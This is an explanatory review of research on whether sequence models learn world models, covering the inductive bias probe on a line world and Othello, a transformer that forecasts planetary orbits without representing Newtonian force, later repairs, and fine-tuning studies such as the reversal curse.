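|---|---|---|---|---|
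| RNN | 0.346 | 0.574 | 0.749 | 0.803 |
| LSTM | 0.456 | 0.782 | 0.718 | 0.921 |
| Transformer | 0.268 | 0.483 | 0.742 | 0.677 |
| Mamba | 0.260 | 0.571 | 0.771 | 0.866 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.244 | 0.617 | 0.785 | 0.864 |

If the scores use the rescaling above, we can convert them back to rates of agreement. The trained LSTM gave two sequences the same label 89% of the time when they ended at the same position and 54% of the time when they didn't. The trained transformer's rates were 74% and 66%, and an oracle's would be 100% and 50%. So the transformer extrapolated only slightly by position. This is a poor result for such a simple world, because 100 examples would almost certainly include all five positions, which is all an oracle needs.

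Training did help, though. The untrained transformer's predictions for two sequences agreed about 63% of the time whether or not the sequences ended at the same position, so it had no bias toward the position. The recurrent networks may do better because they have to keep what they need in a running summary, and on this line they need only the position. A transformer can look back at any earlier call, so it has less need to store the position in one place. This explanation would fit the shortcuts that Liu and colleagues found in transformers, but the probe doesn't test it.

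### Othello openings

In Othello the state is the whole board, which made the inputs harder to choose. If the researchers had sampled games at random, any two sequences that led to the same board would nearly always have contained the same moves in a different order. A model could then have scored well by checking which moves had occurred, without working out the colour of any disc. To prevent this, the researchers listed all legal ten-move openings, picked a board that many of them reach, and used the legal reorderings of the moves that lead to it. This gave 210 openings, or 2,100 inputs including all their shorter beginnings.

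The precaution works only for the complete openings, because two partial openings of, for example, four moves can still contain different moves. Partial openings make up nine tenths of the inputs. The test also covers only the first ten moves of a game and only openings related to a single board.

The networks had trained on 20 million games, and their top predictions were legal at least 99.2% of the time. Their scores were:

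| Network | R-IB, untrained | R-IB, trained | D-IB, untrained | D-IB, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNN | 0.228 | 0.632 | 0.990 | 0.797 |
| LSTM | 0.438 | 0.563 | 0.681 | 0.610 |
| Transformer | 0.708 | 0.703 | 0.843 | 0.624 |
| Mamba | 0.303 | 0.682 | 0.929 | 0.728 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.468 | 0.653 | 0.896 | 0.694 |

Training left the transformer's R-IB unchanged and lowered its D-IB from 0.843 to 0.624. Both before and after training, the transformer gave matching labels to about 85% of pairs that led to the same board. For pairs that led to different boards, training raised agreement from 58% to 69%. By this measure, training on 20 million games made the transformer less likely to extrapolate based on the board. In the other networks, training raised R-IB but lowered D-IB.

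Vafa and colleagues write that all the models did worse on Othello than on the line. That is true of D-IB, though only barely for the RNN, which scored 0.797 on Othello and 0.803 on the line. But R-IB was higher on Othello for every trained network except the LSTM.

The scores also depend on how many labelled examples the models get. With 10 examples instead of 100, the trained transformer's R-IB was 0.862 and its D-IB was 0.363. With 500, they were 0.578 and 0.853. A model with only a few examples tends to give most inputs the same label, which raises R-IB and lowers D-IB, so a score is hard to interpret without knowing the size of the dataset. The gap between the two rates of agreement can be compared across dataset sizes. For the transformer, it rose from 11 percentage points with 10 examples to 22 with 500, still less than half of the ideal 50.

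Another version of the study has results for networks trained on only 7.7 million tokens, roughly 130,000 games. The transformer's top prediction was legal 91.5% of the time, compared with 99.9% after the larger training run. Its R-IB was 0.668 and its D-IB 0.593, not much lower than the scores in the table. So a large improvement on the next-token test came with only a small change in how the transformer extrapolated.

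### Boards with the same legal moves

If the models don't group sequences by board, they may group them by which next moves are legal. Vafa and colleagues suspected that the original training encourages this, because a model can predict the legal next moves without distinguishing between boards that allow the same ones.

To test this, they split the pairs of inputs that lead to different states into two groups, depending on whether the two states have the same legal next moves, and computed D-IB for each group. On the line, only pairs among positions 2, 3 and 4 have the same legal calls. If a model groups states by their legal moves, D-IB should be lower for pairs with the same legal moves. It was lower for every network:

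| Network | Line, same legal calls | Line, different legal calls | Othello, same legal moves | Othello, different legal moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNN | 0.740 | 0.844 | 0.521 | 0.798 |
| LSTM | 0.873 | 0.952 | 0.519 | 0.610 |
| Transformer | 0.626 | 0.710 | 0.458 | 0.625 |
| Mamba | 0.764 | 0.933 | 0.485 | 0.729 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.778 | 0.920 | 0.553 | 0.694 |

The researchers report that all these differences are statistically significant. For the LSTM on the line, the printed standard errors are too large to establish significance on their own, but a paired comparison could be more precise because both scores come from the same fine-tuned copies. With the smaller training set, the LSTM's two Othello scores were nearly identical, at 0.447 and 0.448.

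The models don't fully merge states with the same legal moves. If they did, D-IB would be 0 for pairs of such states. The transformer's scores on the line mean that it gave the same label to 69% of these pairs, slightly more than the 65% for other pairs.

In Othello the preference was stronger, but it explains almost none of the low D-IB. The overall score is a weighted average of the scores for the two groups. For the transformer,

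0.624 = w · 0.458 + (1 − w) · 0.625,

so w, the share of different-board pairs that have the same legal moves, is about 0.6%. Rounding makes this figure uncertain, but the other networks' scores also imply a share of around 1% or less. If the transformer had distinguished those boards perfectly, its overall D-IB would hardly have changed. The low score comes from pairs of boards that have different legal moves. On the line, where the same calculation gives a share of 39%, grouping by legal calls can matter more.

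Another experiment also supports the hypothesis. The researchers fine-tuned the Othello networks to output the entire board. Even when a predicted board had errors, its legal moves often matched those of the true board. The researchers conclude that the models often recover just enough of the board to work out the legal moves. This evidence would be weaker if a few random errors also often left the legal moves unchanged. They could, because many discs have no effect on which moves are legal.

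### Whether the scores predict transfer

The probe uses meaningless labels, so its practical value depends on whether its scores predict performance on real tasks. Vafa and colleagues trained the networks on three new Othello tasks that depend only on the board. In "majority tiles", the network predicts whether there are more black or white discs; in "board balance", whether black has more discs in the top or the bottom half; and in "edge balance", whether black has more discs along the edge. They summarized the probe's scores as R-IB/(1 − D-IB) and correlated this ratio with accuracy on each task. They report correlations of 0.477, 0.653 and 0.960, and conclude that models with better probe scores transfer better.

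These correlations are unsigned, however, which means that the researchers dropped any minus signs. Their published scores are enough to restore them:

| Network | R-IB/(1 − D-IB) | Majority tiles | Board balance | Edge balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNN, untrained | 22.8 | 75.5% | 80.6% | 81.6% |
| RNN, trained | 3.1 | 79.2% | 85.6% | 96.4% |
| LSTM, untrained | 1.4 | 78.6% | 86.4% | 95.3% |
| LSTM, trained | 1.4 | 90.1% | 92.7% | 98.2% |
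| Transformer, untrained | 4.5 | 75.4% | 85.5% | 96.7% |
| Transformer, trained | 1.9 | 95.6% | 96.5% | 99.6% |
| Mamba, untrained | 4.3 | 81.6% | 88.8% | 95.2% |
| Mamba, trained | 2.5 | 93.7% | 93.1% | 98.9% |
| Mamba-2, untrained | 4.5 | 82.1% | 89.1% | 96.9% |
| Mamba-2, trained | 2.1 | 97.0% | 97.6% | 99.5% |

Let x be the ratio and y the accuracy on edge balance as a fraction. Their averages over the ten rows are 4.85 and 0.958. Multiplying each row's distance from the one average by its distance from the other, and adding up the results, gives −2.91. The squared distances add up to 371.2 for x and 0.0248 for y. The correlation is therefore

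r = −2.91 / √(371.2 · 0.0248) ≈ −0.96.

The correlation matches the published 0.960 in size but is negative, so networks with a higher ratio did worse. The same calculation gives −0.48 for majority tiles and −0.65 for board balance, which also match the published figures in size. In the version with the smaller training set, the correlation for edge balance is −0.54, again the same size as the published figure but with the opposite sign.

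The untrained RNN accounts for −2.55 of the −2.91. Its ratio is 22.8 because its D-IB is 0.990, which means dividing by 0.01. Yet a learner that answers at random also has a D-IB of 1, and this network was not far from that. It gave the same label to 61% of pairs with the same board and about 50% of pairs with different boards. The ratio rewards it for being nearly random. Without this network the correlations are weaker for edge and board balance, but all three remain negative:

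| Summary of the probe's scores | Majority tiles | Board balance | Edge balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-IB/(1 − D-IB), all ten networks | −0.48 | −0.65 | −0.96 |
| R-IB/(1 − D-IB), without the untrained RNN | −0.55 | −0.49 | −0.43 |
| R-IB alone | 0.53 | 0.59 | 0.77 |
| D-IB alone | −0.69 | −0.71 | −0.69 |
| R-IB + D-IB − 1 | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.32 |

The last row uses R-IB + D-IB − 1, which is twice the gap between the two rates of agreement. This is a fairer summary because a constant learner and a random one both score 0. It is almost unrelated to transfer on two of the tasks and weakly related on the third. Higher R-IB alone goes with better transfer, but this may only be because training on games usually raised both. Among the five trained networks, the correlations between R-IB and accuracy are between 0.36 and 0.49, and five networks are too few to distinguish that from chance.

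The caption of the transfer results in the study by Vafa and colleagues gives a different ratio, R-IB/D-IB. Its correlations with accuracy would be 0.70 to 0.78, which don't match the published values. It would also make little sense as a score, because it falls when a model gets better at distinguishing states. As of June 2026, the study's proceedings page carried no correction.

So the published data don't support the claim that networks with higher probe scores transfer better. But training on games improved every network's accuracy on all three tasks. For the transformer, accuracy on majority tiles rose from 75.4% to 95.6%. The transformer had evidently learned something about the board that helps with new tasks, even though training didn't improve its probe scores.

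### What a low score can mean

One explanation for this mismatch is that random labels ignore how similar boards are. Suppose a network represents every board perfectly and fits new labels with a weighted sum over the tiles. This would work well for a task like majority tiles, where boards that differ by one disc nearly always have the same answer. But when the labels are random, the same network will still give similar boards the same label and get a low D-IB, even though its answers depend only on the board. Many boards in the Othello test are similar because they all come from the first ten moves of related openings. The general form of the probe could account for this by allowing only smooth functions of the board and comparing the network with an oracle under the same restriction, but the researchers used the simpler scores here.

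This objection doesn't apply to R-IB. A network whose answers depend only on the board must give the same label to any two sequences that lead to the same board, yet the trained transformer gave different labels to about 15% of such pairs. This is better evidence that the order of the moves affects how it extrapolates. But the effect could be small inside the network, because a tiny difference in activations is enough to change the label when a copy is almost undecided between 0 and 1.

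The scores also combine the effects of the network and the fine-tuning. *The Observer Effect in World Models* (2026) raises this problem in its subtitle, *Invasive Adaptation Corrupts Latent Physics*. Fine-tuning changes the parameters, so it might damage an existing representation. If so, longer fine-tuning should lower R-IB, and R-IB did fall for every Othello network between 10 and 500 steps, from 0.775 to 0.714 for the transformer and from 0.805 to 0.553 for the LSTM. But this could happen without any damage, because copies that have barely started to learn may give most inputs the same label, which would raise R-IB at 10 steps. The problem matters less to someone who plans to fine-tune a model, because the probe measures the combination they will use. The probe is less informative about how the same model would generalize from examples in a prompt.

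State probes and the inductive bias probe can therefore disagree about a network and both be right, because the board may be readable from the activations even if the network doesn't rely on it when it learns something new. The inductive bias probe also avoids a problem with linear probes, whose results depended on whether the researcher labelled discs by colour or by player. Two sequences that lead to the same board under one labelling also do so under the other, so R-IB and D-IB don't change.

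The researcher still has to propose the states in advance. A model that groups inputs more finely than the proposed states scores lower on R-IB, and one that groups them more coarsely scores lower on D-IB, but the scores don't show which grouping the model uses. On the line, a model that combined the position with the last call would get a low R-IB despite tracking the position exactly. Vafa and colleagues could test the grouping by legal moves only because they had thought of it. They acknowledge this limitation and call for methods that would construct a model's implicit world model from its behaviour.

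## 2025 and 2026: planetary orbits predicted without Newton's law

Vafa and colleagues also applied their probe to a transformer they had trained on planetary orbits. It forecast orbits almost perfectly but predicted gravitational force poorly, even after they fine-tuned it on examples. In 2026 another group replied that a transformer will represent these forces if researchers change how it receives the positions and how many past positions it can use. The reply explains part of the failure, but it relies on a different kind of test.

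### Kepler's ellipses and Newton's force

In the early 17th century, Johannes Kepler found three regularities in the motion of the planets. Derman's *The limitations of machine learning in finding the laws of nature* lists them: planets move around the sun in ellipses, the line from the sun to a planet sweeps out equal areas in equal times, and the square of a planet's period is proportional to the cube of its distance from the sun. These laws are enough for forecasting, because one can use past positions to work out the ellipse and how fast the planet moves along it, then continue the curve.

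Isaac Newton explained the ellipses by a force between the sun and the planet,

F = G · m₁ · m₂ / r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. A body's acceleration is the force on it divided by its mass.

For circular orbits, the inverse-square law follows from Kepler's laws in a few steps. A planet that circles at distance r with period T has speed v = 2πr/T. Circular motion requires an acceleration of v²/r toward the centre, which here is 4π²r/T². Kepler's rule for periods gives T² = k · r³ for some constant k, so the acceleration is 4π²/(k · r²). Newton had no force measurements, and Derman stresses that Newton did no experiments and reasoned from Kepler's laws.

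With Newton's law, one can forecast an orbit in small steps. If Δt is a short time interval, then

next position ≈ 2 · current position − previous position + acceleration · Δt².

Suppose a planet circles the sun at distance 1, in units where G times the sun's mass is 1, and we record its position every 0.2 time units. It was at (0.9801, −0.1987) and is now at (1, 0), so its acceleration is (−1, 0). The formula gives (0.9799, 0.1987) for the next position, and the true one is (0.9801, 0.1987). This method needs only the last two positions and the law, while Kepler's needs the whole ellipse. Newton's law also covers cases that a fixed ellipse doesn't, such as a comet passing close to Jupiter.

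### A near-perfect forecaster

Vafa and colleagues simulated 10 million solar systems, each with one to ten planets. The stars had 0.5 to 5 times the sun's mass, and the planets had at most a thousandth of it. The researchers ignored the planets' tiny pull on each other. According to an appendix, they generated each orbit by solving Kepler's equation, which gives a planet's place on its ellipse at any time, so the simulation didn't have to compute a force.

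Each sequence listed the positions of the star and planets at regular intervals, either a week or six months. Kepler had a harder starting point because his data gave the directions of the sun and Mars from a moving earth, so he had to subtract the earth's orbit, which he didn't yet know. Pavel Panchekha explains this in a post on Kepler's problem as a test for language models.

The researchers divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins between −50 and 50 astronomical units (AU), where one AU is the earth's average distance from the sun. Each bin is about two million kilometres wide and has its own token. They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 20 billion of these tokens.

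The model's forecasts had an R² above 0.9999 on solar systems it hadn't trained on, where an R² of 1 means the predictions account for all the variation in the true values. One step ahead, its squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than that of repeating the last position, and a hundred steps ahead it was still about 1,000 times smaller.

The researchers then ran the general form of the inductive bias probe, which compares a model's extrapolations from small datasets with those of an oracle. The state consisted of six numbers, which gave the planet's relative position and velocity and the two masses. The researchers built 100 datasets, each with 100 sequences labelled with a weighted sum of these numbers, and used different weights for each dataset. The model often gave similar predictions for very different states, and its predictions often differed even when the states were very similar.

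In a more direct test, the researchers fine-tuned the transformer to predict the size and direction of the force on each planet in our solar system, using 1% of the true forces as training data. The predictions were again poor. An oracle that knew the true states did well with the same labels by predicting from the labelled points with the nearest states.

### Five formulas from one model

To find out which law the force predictions followed, the researchers used symbolic regression. This is a computer search through formulas for one that fits the data well and stays fairly short. They allowed addition, multiplication, sine, cosine, exponentials and inverses. They fine-tuned the transformer on the size of the force in about 9,000 systems of one star and one planet, and had it predict the force in 1,000 others. Then they searched for a formula that gave its predictions from the true masses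 and distance, using five samples of 1,000 predictions:

| Predictions | Formula, up to a constant factor |
|---|---|
| Newton's law | m₁ · m₂ / r² |
| Sample 1 | [sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45] / (1/r + m₂) |
| Sample 2 | cos(cos(2.19 · m₁)) |
| Sample 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) |
| Sample 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| Sample 5 | cos(cos(exp(m₂))) |

Vafa and colleagues call each sample a galaxy and conclude that the transformer extrapolates as if it constructed a different law for each one. Their appendix doesn't support this, because it describes the samples as random draws from a single test set, and the same fine-tuned model made all the predictions. A model can't follow a different law in each random draw. More likely, no short formula fits its predictions, so the search returned whichever formula happened to score best on each sample.

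One of the five formulas is nearly constant. If m₁ is the planet's mass in solar masses, then m₁ is at most 0.001 and cos(cos(2.19 · m₁)) is 0.540 for every planet in the data. If m₂ is the planet's mass, the formula for sample 5 always gives about 0.858. So the table shows that the force predictions don't follow Newton's law, without identifying what they follow instead.

The same search recovered Newton's law from the oracle's predictions in all five samples. The oracle used only the labels of the two most similar states, and nothing in it represents an inverse square. So accurate predictions are enough for the search to find the law, even if the predictor contains nothing like it.

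The wide range of forces may also have favoured the oracle. Planet masses in the simulation vary by a factor of 10,000, star masses by 10, and the squared size of the orbits by almost 20,000, so the largest forces are about two billion times the smallest. The researchers trained the transformer on squared error and deliberately didn't rescale the forces within each solar system. Unless they rescaled them in some other way, a few massive planets close to their stars would have dominated the transformer's training, a problem the oracle avoids because it copies labels.

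### Whether positions determine the force

A more basic objection is that the positions of a light planet don't contain enough information to work out the force on it. Its acceleration is

F / m_planet = G · m_star / r²,

so its own mass cancels. Two planets with masses of 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻³ can follow the same path around the same star, while the force on one is 10,000 times the force on the other. Statisticians would say that the force isn't identifiable from the positions. Even a learner that applied Newton's law perfectly could not predict it, so failure on this task alone isn't evidence against a Newtonian world model.

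The objection applies mainly to the symbolic regression. When the researchers asked for arrows, they scaled the forces so that the longest arrow in each sequence had length 1. Both masses then cancel, and an arrow at distance r has length (r_min/r)², where r_min is the planet's smallest distance in the sequence. The arrow always points to the sun, so the positions determine the correct answer. In the probe's datasets, the planet's mass was so small that it should have contributed almost nothing to the weighted sums, unless the researchers rescaled it.

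For the symbolic regression, Vafa and colleagues added the true force at two randomly chosen points of each test orbit to the fine-tuning data. In principle, one point is enough to determine the force along the whole orbit, because F · r² is constant. For example, a force of 8 at distance 1 implies a force of 2 at distance 2. But these labels were in the fine-tuning set, not in the input, so the model had to memorize a constant for each of 1,000 test systems and recall it when given that system's trajectory. A model with a strong bias toward Newton's law could still fail at this.

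They trained another transformer on 10 million pairs of bodies with comparable masses, between 0.0001 and 0.01 solar masses. This answers the objection better, because both bodies now move visibly around their common centre of mass. If one stays three times as far from the centre as the other, it has a third of the other's mass. Their acceleration gives the total mass. Sufficiently precise positions therefore determine the force.

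The results were nearly the same. The transformer again did poorly on the probe, even when the researchers fine-tuned it on two labelled points from each sequence and tested it on the remaining points. Symbolic regression gave F ∝ m₁/exp(r). The researchers call this formula nonsensical, but unlike most of the earlier formulas, it has the force increase with one of the masses and decrease with distance.

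Precision may still have been a problem in some of these sequences. Suppose two bodies with a total mass of 0.01 suns are 20 AU apart, and we record them weekly for 500 weeks. Gravity moves their relative position only about 0.045 AU, or three bins, away from a straight path, so it would be hard to estimate their total mass. Sequences with six-month intervals avoid this problem because they cover far more of the orbit.

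### Three language models and a list of coordinates

Vafa and colleagues gave a similar task to three reasoning models: OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They couldn't fine-tune these models, so they put the examples in the prompt. For each of five solar systems, they listed a planet's coordinates at 450 points in time and the size of the force at ten of those points, and asked for the remaining values. They told the models that the planet was orbiting a sun at the origin, but referred to the forces only as "outcomes".

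The published example shows two of the ten labelled points, which we can check against Newton's law:

| Timestep | Coordinates | Outcome | Squared distance | Outcome × squared distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | (−26.06, −7.01) | 2.908 × 10⁻⁵ | 728.26 | 0.02118 |
| 5 | (−26.04, −7.08) | 2.909 × 10⁻⁵ | 728.21 | 0.02119 |

The product is about 0.0212 both times, as expected under an inverse-square law. But the two distances are almost equal, so these points would also fit nearly any other power of the distance. By the last timestep, the planet has moved from 27.0 to 25.6 AU from the sun. At that distance, an inverse-square law gives 3.23 × 10⁻⁵ and an inverse-cube law gives 3.40 × 10⁻⁵, so one labelled point late in the list would distinguish them. The planet's unknown mass doesn't matter, because a single label fixes the constant.

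A solver who thought of gravity could therefore have filled in the whole list, but most of the models' answers were poor. Symbolic regression on the answers from o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave F ∝ m₁, with no dependence on distance. That formula is hard to interpret, because mass alone could account for most of the variation in force. The force differed more than tenfold between systems but, in most of the five, changed little over the observed stretch of orbit.

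Such models train on many texts that contain Newton's law, so they probably either failed to connect the list with the law or made errors in calculating 450 values. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations. It was also small, with one style of prompt and models from the first half of 2025, and no one seems to have repeated it with newer models.

### Unrelated tokens and accumulating errors

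Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, asked why the orbit transformer had failed and how to repair it. They began with the 7,000 bins. The transformer represents each bin by a list of 768 numbers, called its embedding. These numbers start out random, even for neighbouring bins, so the transformer can learn which bins are close in space only from the orbits. Liu and colleagues call the missing property spatial smoothness.

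They looked for a weighted sum of the 768 numbers that the transformer released by Vafa's group uses for each token that would give the token's coordinate. The best sum had an R² of 0.86. For coordinates spread evenly between −50 and 50 AU, this leaves a typical error of about 11 AU, roughly twice Jupiter's distance from the sun.

In smaller experiments with a point that swings back and forth on a line, the quality of the map depended on the number of bins V and the number of training tokens D:

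1 − R² ≈ 0.52 · D^(−1.15) · V^(1.33).

Doubling the number of bins makes the unexplained share about 2.5 times as large, and it takes about 2.2 times as much data to compensate. With 7,000 bins, more data helped less at large scales, and longer embeddings hardly helped. Cutting the number of bins to 128 greatly improved the map, although wider bins limit the precision of forecasts.

The transformer predicted positions a hundred steps ahead very accurately, so its later layers must have had usable information about which bins lie close together. Liu and colleagues' description of the poor map as a "deal breaker" for world models is therefore too strong. They argue that one can't compute the force without the distance, but they allow that the transformer might store the map in a nonlinear form.

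Token embeddings that don't reflect which coordinate bins are close together could still help explain the probe's results. The labels in the probe's datasets were weighted sums of state variables, which include the coordinates. If neighbouring bins have dissimilar embeddings, the model can infer little from one bin's label about the next, and 100 examples can't cover 7,000 bins. The transformer would then extrapolate badly even on a task that involved positions but no physics.

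One remedy is to give the transformer the coordinates as ordinary numbers and train it to output numbers. Vafa and colleagues had tried this and found that tokens worked better. Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to spatial stability. In training, the model always continues from true positions, but when it generates an orbit, it continues from its own slightly wrong predictions. The errors build up until the planet falls into the sun or flies off. Tokens limit this buildup by forcing every prediction into one of a fixed set of bins.

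They solved the problem by adding random noise to the past positions during training while keeping the true next position as the target. This taught the model to correct small errors in its input. With the best amount of noise, continuous coordinates gave better forecasts than the best choice of bins at every dataset size. Without noise, bins could give better forecasts when there was a lot of data, which would explain what Vafa's group had seen.

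### Short and long memories

These changes improved the forecasts, but the transformer still didn't represent forces precisely. Newton's method requires only the last two positions, whereas a transformer can normally use hundreds. Liu and colleagues therefore varied the context length, the number of past positions available to the model. They call restricting the model to recent positions "temporal locality."

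They trained linear probes to read two kinds of quantity from the activations. The Newtonian ones were the size of the force and its two components. The Keplerian ones were the lengths of the ellipse's two axes and a vector that indicates its orientation and elongation. For each quantity, they kept the result from the best layer:

| Quantities | R² with 2 positions | R² with 100 positions |
|---|---|---|
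| Force | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| Ellipse | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

At intermediate context lengths, the results changed gradually from one pattern to the other. Liu and colleagues conclude that a short context makes the transformer a Newtonian model, which computes forces, and a long context makes it a Keplerian model, which fits an ellipse and continues it. An R² of 0.9 is still fairly high, so each model also represented much of the information that the other represented.

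The longer context also gave more accurate forecasts, because an ellipse fitted to many positions is less sensitive to noise. Training for accuracy alone therefore doesn't favor the Newtonian method when a transformer has a longer context. The force representation became precise only when the researchers prevented the transformer from fitting an ellipse.

### What the repair proves

Vafa's group fine-tuned the transformer and tested its predictions. They didn't look for gravitational forces in its internal representations, although Liu and colleagues write that in the original study forces failed to emerge there. Liu's group did read forces from their models' activations, but they didn't fine-tune the models to predict forces or run the inductive bias probe. The two kinds of test can disagree, as with Othello, so we don't know whether the repair also changes how the model extrapolates.

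The repaired model also had a simpler problem to solve. Every planet orbited the same fixed star, with G times its mass set to 1, and the planets' masses were left out. The "force" in this study is therefore an acceleration that depends only on the planet's current position. Two past positions are enough to predict the next one only because the star's mass never changes. In the original data, the star's mass varied tenfold, so a transformer would need at least three positions to estimate the star's pull and forecast the orbit accurately.

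Some of the R² of 0.999 may also follow from accurate forecasting. By the formula for small steps, the acceleration is approximately

(next position − 2 · current position + previous position) / Δt².

If the activations contain the last two positions and a good forecast of the next in linear form, a linear probe can approximate the acceleration by adding and subtracting them. This can't be the whole explanation, because the approximation is bad for the tightest orbits in the data, which take only about 11 steps. The same method also can't give the size of the force, which isn't a weighted sum of positions. Probing an untrained network, as Li and colleagues did for Othello, would have shown how much of the result came from training, but Liu's group don't report doing so.

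Kepler's and Newton's descriptions of an orbit contain the same information, so the two studies together don't show that the original transformer failed because it had learned Kepler's laws instead of Newton's. For a single planet and a star of known mass, the ellipse, the planet's place on it and its direction of travel determine the planet's position and velocity, and can be calculated from them. If the star's mass is unknown, it can be calculated from the ellipse and the period. A model that extrapolated from the ellipse would therefore give the same prediction for any two inputs in the same Newtonian state. It might find some functions of the state harder to learn than others, but Kepler's laws alone don't explain why the transformer gave different predictions for very similar states.

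The repair shows that the original result isn't a general limit on transformers, and that the input format and context length affect which quantities are easy to read. It is less clear whether the short context counts as a discovery by the model, because the researchers chose two positions already knowing that Newton's equation needs two. Vafa and colleagues themselves call building in such knowledge promising, and cite earlier work that used a network with Newton's laws of motion built in to recover the law of gravitation.

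Liu and colleagues speculate that a model with the right mechanism would generalize to situations far outside its training data, while one that fits curves would not. They didn't test this.

### Tests of force learning after the repair

In *Where Structure Enters a World Model* (2026), Christou, Kar and colleagues tested adaptation more closely. They trained transformers of about the same size as the original on pairs of bodies with comparable masses, using the same 7,000 bins but only 100,000 orbits. They then fine-tuned each transformer to predict forces from 25 labelled points per orbit and tested it on 424 others. They scored the direction of the force by the cosine of the angle between the predicted and true forces, which is 1 when the directions match and 0 when they are at right angles.

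The ordinary transformer averaged 0.337 over 16 orbits, or an angle of about 70 degrees. The correct arrow points to the star, so unknown masses can't explain the error, and the result confirms the original failure. The best of nine versions reached 0.544, or about 57 degrees. It received each planet's position relative to its star, and during training it also had to predict how its internal representation of a body would change as the body moved. Training that emphasizes local change therefore improved adaptation, but the arrows were still far off.

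The advantage remained when the researchers changed the orbits and did no further fine-tuning. With the star's mass doubled, the best version scored 0.413 and the ordinary one 0.271. All these results come from a single pretraining run of each version. Christou and colleagues got mixed results when they repeated the force test with five runs for the ordinary transformer and another version.

A version that computed how the bodies moved relative to each other had the lowest average forecast error, 0.063 AU², but a different version, with an error of 0.140 AU², did best at learning forces. Choosing between these models by forecast error would therefore have meant picking the wrong one for the force task.

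Christou and colleagues also tested models that predict the motion of pendulums and springs from two images. They built mechanics into the forecast itself by having a network learn the system's energy and computing the motion from it. For a pendulum with friction, this cut the average error in acceleration from 10.12 to 0.41 radians per second squared. When they lengthened the rod without giving the network the new length, the error rose to 2.74, still well below the 9.91 of the model without built-in mechanics. The form of the equations still applied to the new pendulum, but the network had learned their details from the old one.

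*Do World Models Learn Global Understanding?* (2026) found that larger models, larger worlds and longer training did not help transformers predict transitions held out of training. It tested them outside physics, in artificial worlds where some transitions are the inverses of others. Transformers trained to predict the next state got every transition they had seen right, but an average of at most 0.4% of the held-out ones. The same transformer got 97% of the held-out inverses right when it was trained on the same paths with a task that required it to combine transitions.

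## 2023 to 2026: what large language models infer from small fine-tuning sets, and what researchers predicted

Large language models also have trouble with inverses when they learn facts. To find out what a model infers from new data, researchers fine-tune it on a small, narrow dataset and ask it other questions. In some experiments, models learned less than the data implied, and in others they changed their behaviour on questions unrelated to the data.

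### Facts that work in only one direction

Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, tested whether a model that learns "A is B" also learns "B is A". They fine-tuned GPT-3 on the invented celebrities that Lampinen and colleagues later used. Thirty facts gave the name first and the description second, and another thirty gave the description first. Thirty more appeared in both orders, so the model had a chance to learn that such facts can be turned round. With 30 paraphrases of each fact in each order, the dataset had 3,600 examples. The largest version of GPT-3 then answered new questions about the facts it had seen in only one order:

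| Order in the training data | Questions in the same order | Questions in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% correct | 0.0% correct |
| Description, then name | 96.7% correct | 0.1% correct |

A model might have an association too weak to produce the right answer. To check, the researchers gave GPT-3 a description and compared the probability of the correct name with that of a random one. They found no significant difference in any of 12 runs, and in 11 of them the correct name was slightly less likely. A dataset of 40,000 examples didn't help either.

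GPT-3 seems to have learned that a certain description follows a name, not that both refer to the same person. Both hypotheses fit the training data. Berglund and colleagues suggest that training on "A is B" changes how the model represents A because this helps it predict B, but that changing how it represents B would not reduce the training loss. They rule out a general inability to reason as the explanation, since models can reverse a fact in the prompt.

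Other work supports the idea that the training objective matters. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports that GLM, a model that learns by filling in blanks, reached about 80% on a reversal task where Llama scored 0%. *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues, 2024) reports that training models on each text both forwards and backwards, while keeping names intact, greatly improved the models' performance on reversals.

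The reversal curse's effect on facts from a model's original training is less clear. Berglund and colleagues found that GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time but, given a parent it had named, could name the child only 33% of the time. They suspect that web text seldom puts the parent first, but they couldn't inspect the training data. GPT-4 may also have learned to avoid questions about private people, although Llama models without such training showed a similar gap.

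Lampinen and colleagues found an exception in which fine-tuning did produce some reversals, and it may have a similar explanation. They replaced the words in a hierarchy of 110 real categories with nonsense words and wrote 2,200 short articles about it. With the real words put back, a model that had read "birds include eagles" sometimes accepted "eagles are a type of bird". The articles might also have mentioned that eagles have wings. The model may therefore have connected eagles to birds through wings, using an association in the trained direction instead of reversing one.

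### Hidden facts in scattered examples

Fine-tuning can also teach a model something that no single example contains. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) gave five cities, including Paris and Tokyo, labels such as "City 50337". They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on 25,225 statements giving the distance or direction between a labelled city and a known one at least 2,000 kilometres away. Locating a point on the globe takes more than one distance, and three are usually enough.

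When the researchers asked which city a label stood for, the model gave the right name 56% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing at random among the five cities. It could also use the city's identity to answer a question about food. Given a choice between local foods from the right country and its neighbours, it put an average probability of 57% on the right food. The training data included no questions of either kind, and the researchers didn't let the model write out any reasoning.

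They got similar results on other tasks:

- After training on inputs and outputs of 19 simple functions, such as adding 14, GPT-3.5 could often write a function's definition. It could also work out an input from an output, although it had seen only the opposite order.
- After training on individual coin flips, models gave a higher probability to a bias of 0.8 if their coin really had that bias than if its bias was 0.7. This difference identified the right coin for 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models and all eight GPT-4 models.
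- When the examples came from a mixture of two functions and no name referred to either, models did better than the baseline at identifying the pair, but still did poorly.

In the city task, the model seems to have learned a compact hypothesis, that the label means Paris, rather than a long list of distances. One reason may be that it could already estimate distances from Paris, so treating the label like the word "Paris" would improve thousands of predictions at once. The model has no comparable knowledge to reuse for an invented celebrity. Treutlein and colleagues similarly suggest that the reversal curse doesn't apply to functions because the model can already invert them.

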